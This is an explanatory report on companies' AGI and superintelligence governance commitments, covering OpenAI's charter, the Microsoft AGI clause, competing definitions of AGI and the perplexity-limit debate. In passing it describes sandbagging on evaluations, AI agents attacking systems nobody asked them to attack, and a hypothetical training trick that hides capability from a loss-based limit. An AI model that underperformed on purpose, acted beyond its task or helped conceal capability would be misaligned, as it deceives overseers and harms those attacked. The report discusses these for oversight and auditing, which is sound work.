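# Governing AGI and Superintelligence Inside Companies: What the Proposals Require and Why They Are Hard to Verify

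## What companies have promised and how such a promise is built

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published rules for how they will act when those systems match or surpass people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, included an early one in its 2018 charter. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others followed with longer policies from 2023 onward, and by late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both proposing limits that would bind their rivals too. The rules vary and include holding a system back from release, pausing its training, helping a competitor and letting inspectors in. Nearly all are voluntary, and many are worded so loosely that an outsider could not tell whether a company had kept its promise.

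### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but companies set the threshold differently. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's safety researchers set it at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, according to a survey of company plans compiled in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

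A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Which companies qualify changes as models improve, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed model size or amount of computing power.

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a promise to hold a model back is worth little if someone can steal the weights. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

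In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries, finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining. A rule that covers only pretraining may therefore miss a good part of the progress.

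An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It can underestimate a model's abilities, either because the testers don't try hard enough or because the model performs below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code for the next model, before or without public release.

### Five parts of a commitment

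A promise about AGI or superintelligence needs five parts before anyone outside the company can rely on it. The first is a trigger, the condition that obliges the company to act. If that condition is a measured quantity, the trigger needs a threshold, the level that counts as meeting it. The second is a response, which sets out what the company will do, for how long, and what would let it resume. Third, someone must be responsible for declaring that the condition has been met. Fourth, outsiders need evidence that the company does not control alone. Fifth, the company must lose something if it breaks the promise.

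Policy writers often speak of "if-then commitments", a phrase that covers only the trigger and the response. The other three parts are easier to leave out because a promise sounds complete without them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. It similarly recommends that a commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it, and that companies report publicly on what they did. It also notes that voluntary measures carry no penalty for noncompliance and are often not monitored.

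Take an invented promise of seven words: "We will pause if we build AGI."

| Part | What the promise supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A condition: "if we build AGI" | Whose definition of AGI, and which test shows that a model meets it |
| Response | A verb: "pause" | Whether training, internal deployment or only sales would stop, for how long, and what would end the pause |
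| Decision-maker | "We" | Whether the chief executive, the board or an outsider makes the finding, and whether that person profits from a "no" |
| Evidence | Nothing | How anyone outside would learn that the company had built AGI, or that it had paused |
| Consequence | Nothing | What the company loses if it carries on |

A company could technically keep this promise by halting sales for a week while its staff kept using the model to train a successor. It could also put off the pause indefinitely by finding some task that the model still did badly. The pause would also start oddly late, once the weights already existed.

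A fuller version might require the company to stop training a model and stop using it internally within a week of an outside evaluator finding that it does a listed set of jobs as well as the people who hold them. Only a board committee whose members own no shares could lift the pause. The evaluator would keep access to the training logs throughout and publish what it sees, and if the company carried on anyway, it would forfeit money it had already placed with a third party. Each of those clauses is debatable, especially the list of jobs, and a chief executive would be far more reluctant to sign this version. Some vagueness is defensible, because nobody in 2018 could have written a good test for the systems of 2026. But a promise can leave room to adapt by stating who may change the terms and how, and the seven words do not include that either.

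### The kinds of proposal so far

The real proposals come in five kinds, and each tends to be strong in a different part.

The standard example of a founding charter is OpenAI's, from 2018. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger. Companies have promised almost nothing as drastic since. The charter does not specify who would estimate the odds or judge the rival's values.

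Contract clauses are rarer. The known case is the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which dates from their 2019 partnership and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Unlike a charter, a contract has a second party who can go to court, but that party will be defending its own commercial interest, which may not coincide with safety.

Most of the detail in companies' promises is in their safety frameworks, policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one calls for. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR counted sixteen companies that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such a framework, four more that joined later, and twelve that had published one. Some frameworks include a promise to pause.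 In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute reviewed eight companies and found language about pausing development or deployment at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It described no such commitment at xAI and found no public policy on existential risk at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, while Z.ai said it was preparing one. None of the eight had published a quantitative safety plan, meaning a numerical bound on the chance that the company's control over an AI system fails.

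Most essays proposing common limits date from 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, set the pattern. In it, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, an arrangement he compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third step would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

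Two essays from OpenAI followed in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's figures. Eight days later, OpenAI called for agreed limits on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the second essay did not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty.

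An essay is not binding unless its author also makes a commitment. Amodei committed Anthropic to the embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included both proposals for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

In a joint accord, several companies sign the same text. One example is the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, which has six signatories and which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatures are the strength of a joint accord, but the text usually has to be mild for competitors to sign it together.

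### OpenAI's 2023 statement and its 2026 principles

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, outlined much of what companies now propose. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that because the technology might pose an existential risk, rules for it could not be left until after the fact.

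They made three proposals. First, the leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. Second, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, should oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would be exempt from these controls. Third, someone had to find out how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question.

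Measured against the five parts, the statement is better built than much of what came later. It has a kind of trigger, a response, a body to decide, and evidence from inspections and from tracking compute and energy use, but it gives no numbers and makes no promises. It suggests that companies "could voluntarily agree" to begin on what the agency might one day require, but does not say that OpenAI would. It also argues that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. A yearly cap would seem to have the same problem with any developer who stayed outside the agreement, which the statement does not address.

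Nearly three years later, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's guiding principles in *Our principles* under five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. As in 2023, he wants key decisions to be made through democratic processes and not by AI companies alone. He also still expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects until they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The 2026 text drops the yearly cap, the inspectorate and the threshold, and it gives no criterion for when such a period has begun.

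In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compares the new text with the 2018 charter and notes that it also omits the promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. Desmarais reads this as the end of the promise. That may be right, but Altman neither withdraws the charter clause nor mentions it. He does promise to be open about when and why the principles change, which makes his silence on this point more awkward.

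### Why companies write such rules, and why critics discount them

The first reason companies give is danger. Amodei wrote that two developments had changed his mind about slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. By his account, a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how such systems go wrong.

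Competition gives them a second reason. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so a cautious executive has reason to want a rule that covers everyone. OpenAI said in its charter that it worried late AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. Its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the charter clause and a cap on investors' earnings as ways to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. Amodei hopes to make use of competition by getting companies to try to outdo each other on safety.

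There is also little law in this area. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 intended them to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Voluntary rules have advantages in the meantime. Wang and colleagues note that they let companies try different approaches and follow one set of rules across countries with different legal systems.

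Critics start from the same facts about competition and draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and asks why anyone would then let the companies police themselves. Karpf adds that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, his company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This does not refute the proposal, since a rule can be good even if it benefits the person who proposed it, but it does make Amodei's sincerity poor evidence that Anthropic will comply once compliance becomes expensive.

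Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They acknowledge that these are hard standards for a young field, but estimate that a company could reach 54%, three times the median, by copying the best practice of its peers on every point. They also found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or determine afterwards whether it had complied.

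Companies can also rewrite their own rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Revisions may well improve a policy, but a company's promise is weaker than it looks when published if the company can change it at will.

Companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. On the security of model weights, which any promise to hold back a model depends on, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of the eleven mostly do not build their own models. Others may protect their weights well and have sound security reasons for not describing how. Because the researchers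 counted only what companies had disclosed, a zero could mean that a company neglected security or that it kept its measures private, and the public record does not show which.

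## Using "AGI" itself as the trigger

The simplest trigger for a promise about AGI is AGI itself. OpenAI and Microsoft used that trigger for almost seven years, with large sums at stake. Under their 2019 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology stopped at AGI, and the companies rewrote the terms more than once before dropping the trigger in April 2026. The clause never required OpenAI to pause anything, so it is an imperfect guide to how a safety promise would work. But both companies had strong commercial reasons to define AGI precisely, so their failure to do so was probably not due to a lack of effort.

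### From "pre-AGI" technology to a profit test

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract, which became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, used a different definition. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it followed the charter's wording almost exactly, defining AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A system that was better than people at bookkeeping, customer support and routine programming might meet that definition without mastering any field to the level of a world expert.

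VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that the resulting system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) described such a declaration as the only risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran through 2030. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration, since it could keep its best systems or sell them on new terms, and Microsoft from a late one. The board's charitable mission offered some protection against an opportunistic declaration, as did OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for money and computers, but that dependence would have discouraged an honest declaration just as much.

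In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement between the two companies the year before had set a financial test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the report. Under the agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the charter-style wording and notes that OpenAI did not then expect its first annual profit until 2029.

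The test makes sense as a financial term but has much less to do with intelligence. OpenAI's early investors had accepted a cap on their returns, and the new condition protected their chance to collect up to that cap before they lost the technology. It also moved the advantage towards Microsoft, because a capability claim alone could no longer end the licence.

OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* mentions claims that the company had considered doing so based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. These claims are second-hand, and OpenAI made no such declaration. If they are accurate, the company considered using one narrow skill as proof of general intelligence to release itself from a contract.

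### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI, as part of the deal that let OpenAI restructure as a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Fortune (2025) counted the new terms as significant concessions to Microsoft, since OpenAI could previously decide alone.

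Whether AGI had been reached now mattered less, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI. OpenAI would therefore still benefit from an earlier finding, at Microsoft's expense.

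Other terms, however, gave Microsoft reasons to favor an early declaration. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, its models had to stay under a compute limit until AGI was declared. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, so it would have shared in OpenAI's profits once OpenAI was free of its obligations.

Neither company published who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them or what test they would apply. When The Verge published *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, the companies had released nothing about how they would choose the experts, and OpenAI declined to add anything. TechRadar listed the same gaps. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement on Microsoft's blog that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but this was of little use to readers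 who had seen neither.

The published terms also had the panel verify a declaration of AGI only after OpenAI made one, a limit that better-known experts would not have fixed. That suits a contract in which the main worry is a false claim of AGI. With a promise to pause, the worry is that the company won't admit it has reached the trigger, because admitting it would lose the company time and money, so a panel that waits for the admission might never meet.

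The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the percentage is 20 and that the companies did not specify the cap. Willison and Hayden Field, a reporter at The Verge, both read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. In *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, Field adds that the panel is gone too and that OpenAI may never have to announce AGI.

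The companies replaced the AGI trigger with dates and sums of money, which an accountant can check. On the published terms, neither company now gains or loses anything contractually by calling a system AGI. This removes a motive for distorting the judgment of whether a system is AGI, but it also ends the best-known case in which that judgment had a legal consequence.

### Putting a number on AGI

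Researchers have tried to define AGI in a way that outsiders could test, and they had many definitions to choose from. METR traces one to 1997, when an author writing about international security described AI that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a study of how competing definitions of AGI lead to competing verdicts, cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

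*Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold for AGI with five levels. It rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. In METR's summary, systems at the lowest level, "Emerging", match unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and those at the highest, "Superhuman", outperform all skilled people. Chatbots of the time, such as ChatGPT, counted as Emerging. Aguilera Briones notes that the paper applied the usual meaning of AGI to the next level up, "Competent".

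A company could use a scale of capability levels in its safety policy by attaching heavier duties to each higher level. The scale doesn't settle which level counts as AGI, and Google DeepMind's own safety researchers later set the bar at the 99th percentile, close to the top of the scale.

The most detailed attempt so far is *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper builds on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups using more than a century of test results. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points divided among smaller tests. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2 points each. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

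| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

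Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience.

The choice of abilities matters as much as the scores. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of the 33 authors, had earlier listed sixteen broad human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which borrows the ten for a different purpose, explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". They also distinguish human-level AI from economy-level AI, and warn that their score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore reach 100% without meeting the charter's definition, or meet it while scoring poorly on one of the ten abilities.

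Another problem with adding up the points, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), is that an ordinary average lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A model with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the overall score zero, as it would for GPT-5. The 100% threshold avoids this problem because it leaves no gaps. But a company that wanted an earlier warning, say at 85%, would have to decide which gaps to overlook.

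Using the score as a trigger also requires someone to keep measuring. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that people can assess a model by hand with the best tests available. This makes the definition harder to game by training on the answers, but two assessors could reach different totals. As of August 2026, their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% should not be read as an estimate for the models of late 2026.

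### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer finishes a model in December 2026 that programs and does mathematics at expert level and can work for a day or more without help. It still misreads some diagrams, and it keeps nothing from one job to the next except the notes it saves in files. The model and its numbers are invented, but its profile is meant to resemble a strong current system.

Under the charter wording, whether a model is AGI depends on what counts as work. If jobs done at a computer account for 60% of all pay, and a model outperforms people at 70% of this work and none of the rest, it outperforms them at 42% of all work, measured by pay, which is less than "most". A judge who thinks physical work does not belong in a test of intelligence would exclude it, raising the share to 70% and making the model AGI without any new test. The judge would also have to decide whether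 "humans" means people working alone or people using last year's AI, and whether a model is "highly autonomous" if someone checks its output every evening.

If the profit test counts only money already earned, a developer far short of $100 billion has not met it. But the reported wording concerns the ability to generate profits, so the judge would have to forecast sales over an unspecified period. A fairly ordinary product might qualify by making $5 billion a year in profit for twenty years. The forecast also depends on competition, since the same system may stop qualifying if three rivals release equally good models and prices fall. Counting only actual profits has a worse problem, because a developer that kept a dangerous model off the market would earn nothing from selling it, and the system that most needed containing might never meet the test.

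Suppose the model gets full marks in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and speed, for 50 points. Another 8 for working memory, 7 for retrieval, 7 for vision and 8 for hearing bring the total to 80. The score for long-term storage depends on the assessor. One who insists that the model itself must retain what it learns would give it zero, while another might accept the saved notes and give it 8, for a total of 88. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities rather than strategies that compensate for missing ones, which favours the lower figure. Neither total is AGI, but if a company had set its threshold for pausing at 85%, whether it had to pause would depend on whether the assessor counted the notes.

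Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a stylized claim that AGI has already arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a ladder of capabilities, a battery of psychological tests or the efficiency with which a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so some of the results may be out of date. Even with better models, the definitions would probably still disagree because they measure different things.

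### Whether the word is worth keeping

The most serious problem with using AGI as a safety trigger is that a system's abilities are uneven. The harm it can do depends mostly on its strongest abilities, which may become dangerous before its weakest are good enough for it to count as general. The invented model might already find security flaws faster than any human team, but a pause set for a score of 100% would not begin until its memory and hearing also reached the required level. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues includes keeping time to music, so poor rhythm alone could delay the pause. A lower threshold would help only if the company knew in advance which weaknesses made a model safe to continue with.

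A vague definition of AGI leaves the decision to whoever interprets it. Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" conceals choices about which humans, which tasks and what conditions, and that these choices largely determine the verdict. A definition written by someone who profits from a particular answer is less fit to serve as a public standard, though that doesn't make it false. OpenAI's definition may also come late. The Decoder reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point. This is reasonable for a research project but would be a serious defect in a trigger, because the company would choose the test after seeing the system to be tested.

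There is a decent case for using "AGI" as the trigger, even though Altman himself has called it "not a super useful term". People who have never heard of pretraining loss have some idea of what it would mean for a machine to do most of their work, and a company that broke a promise about AGI would have trouble passing it off as a technical adjustment. The term also gives a board, a workforce and a government one moment to prepare for. A long list of narrow triggers has no such moment, and a system might stay just below every one of them while taking over most of a company's work. A vague term can also be workable. Courts apply standards such as "reasonable care" every day, with the help of independent judges who give reasons and build up precedents.

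However, the public meaning of a term can change. The White House now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which would make a promise worded that way either empty or absurdly strict. The comparison with courts also works only if a company accepts something like a court, and the OpenAI–Microsoft panel, with its secret criteria, was not one.

The term "AGI" seems most useful as a backstop behind more specific triggers. Before training begins, a company could publish a list of jobs and a method of weighting them, and let an outside panel open an inquiry without waiting for a declaration from the company. If the panel found that the model outperformed people at more than half of the weighted list, the company would begin its promised response, even if no narrower trigger had been met. Critics would argue over the list, but they could do so before anyone knew which choices would cost the company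 money.

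## Using a measured score as the trigger

Using a measured score as the trigger could let a company avoid arguing over what "AGI" means. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on limits tied to their models' perplexity and other measurements. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that perplexity would make a poor limit if companies used it alone. Each published his company's figures, which developers rarely do. They agree on most of the facts, and both want companies to share measures for slowing down. They disagree about how much a single score leaves out. An outside researcher had published an estimate of this four days before Kaplan replied.

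### What the score measures

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. To score a model, testers run it over text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. The average is the cross-entropy loss, L:

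L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power L.

Suppose the text is "cats chase mice" and each word is one token. The model gives "cats" a probability of 1/8, "chase" 1/4 and "mice" 1/2. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, 1.39, is the loss. The perplexity is e to the power 1.39, or 4, which means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

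Raschka identifies the perplexity figures that OpenAI published as log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score less than 0.8, but true perplexity can't fall below 1 because no probability can exceed 1. The losses are easy to convert into true perplexities. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each level.

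| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | under 0.8 | about 2.2 or less | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

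A model with a perplexity of 2 does as well as one that always gives the right token a 50% probability. For GPT-3.5, the equivalent probability is about 37%.

### Pachocki's case for a shared limit

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence from one simpler process, which is training a model to predict a very large body of data. Predicting data well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, because a good predictor can store likely passages in very few bits. If he is right, the loss (the model's prediction error) tracks the source of its abilities, while a test of coding or chemistry tracks only one of the results.

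He also argues that loss is more practical than most benchmarks, because models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, and it can then no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI has used loss as a consistent measure for years, and by his account lower values have reliably come before new abilities. In his main example, as recounted by KIberblick, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

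Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The next limit would then apply. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wants companies to agree on common ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. He does not say where the first limit should sit or when it should start. Unlike most such promises, the proposal describes what would end a pause, but no company can break it until the first limit is set.

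Choosing a threshold is hard partly because the speed of progress is in dispute. OpenAI's figures give the loss of 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI less than five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

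The break in the trend may reflect OpenAI's own history more than any general acceleration. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The curve fits this account, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. He doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

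Indexes that combine the results of many benchmarks show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Progress there can raise benchmark results while the loss barely changes. If they are right, loss measures only one of two sources of progress, and OpenAI made little use of that source for most of the period from 2023 to 2025.

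Pachocki concedes much of this and lists four weaknesses of his measure: companies can't easily compare their figures, the score does not translate into specific tasks, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The last weakness affects how companies would space a series of limits. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss can't fall to zero. Near its minimum, a fall of 0.01 might represent as large a jump in ability as a fall of 0.05 does today. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow larger jumps in ability between one limit and the next as models became more dangerous.

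### Kaplan's three objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a trigger that allowed such forecasts could stop a company before it made weights it had promised not to make. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) describes the curve that Kaplan published in return for OpenAI's. It runs from the first Claude model to Anthropic's most capable internal system. Because each company uses its own text and units, readers can compare the curves' slopes but not their heights. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

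Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his examples. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
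| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

If companies had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.90, the agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A safety limit needs an upper bound so that a company that complies can know its model is not too capable.

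The capability scores in his examples come from one of the two companies in the argument, which is a weakness. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't reproduce its scores or compare them directly with the public ones. The public index is nevertheless consistent with his examples. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering.

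The second objection is that a company could make its model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that changes to training could do this at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that could be extremely capable but never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one Z in the test text would make the loss infinite.

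That trick would be obvious, but smaller ones might go unnoticed. Suppose a developer trains a model with a loss of 0.76 to assign a probability of one in a million to one correct token in every hundred, chosen by a hidden rule. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8 instead of about 0.76. This raises the average loss to 0.89, which is close to GPT-4's, and a little further training might remove the behavior.

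Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think competent auditors could catch most of this by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. Honest changes that happen to raise the loss would be harder to judge. A company might have sound technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to switch to a different way of splitting text into tokens.

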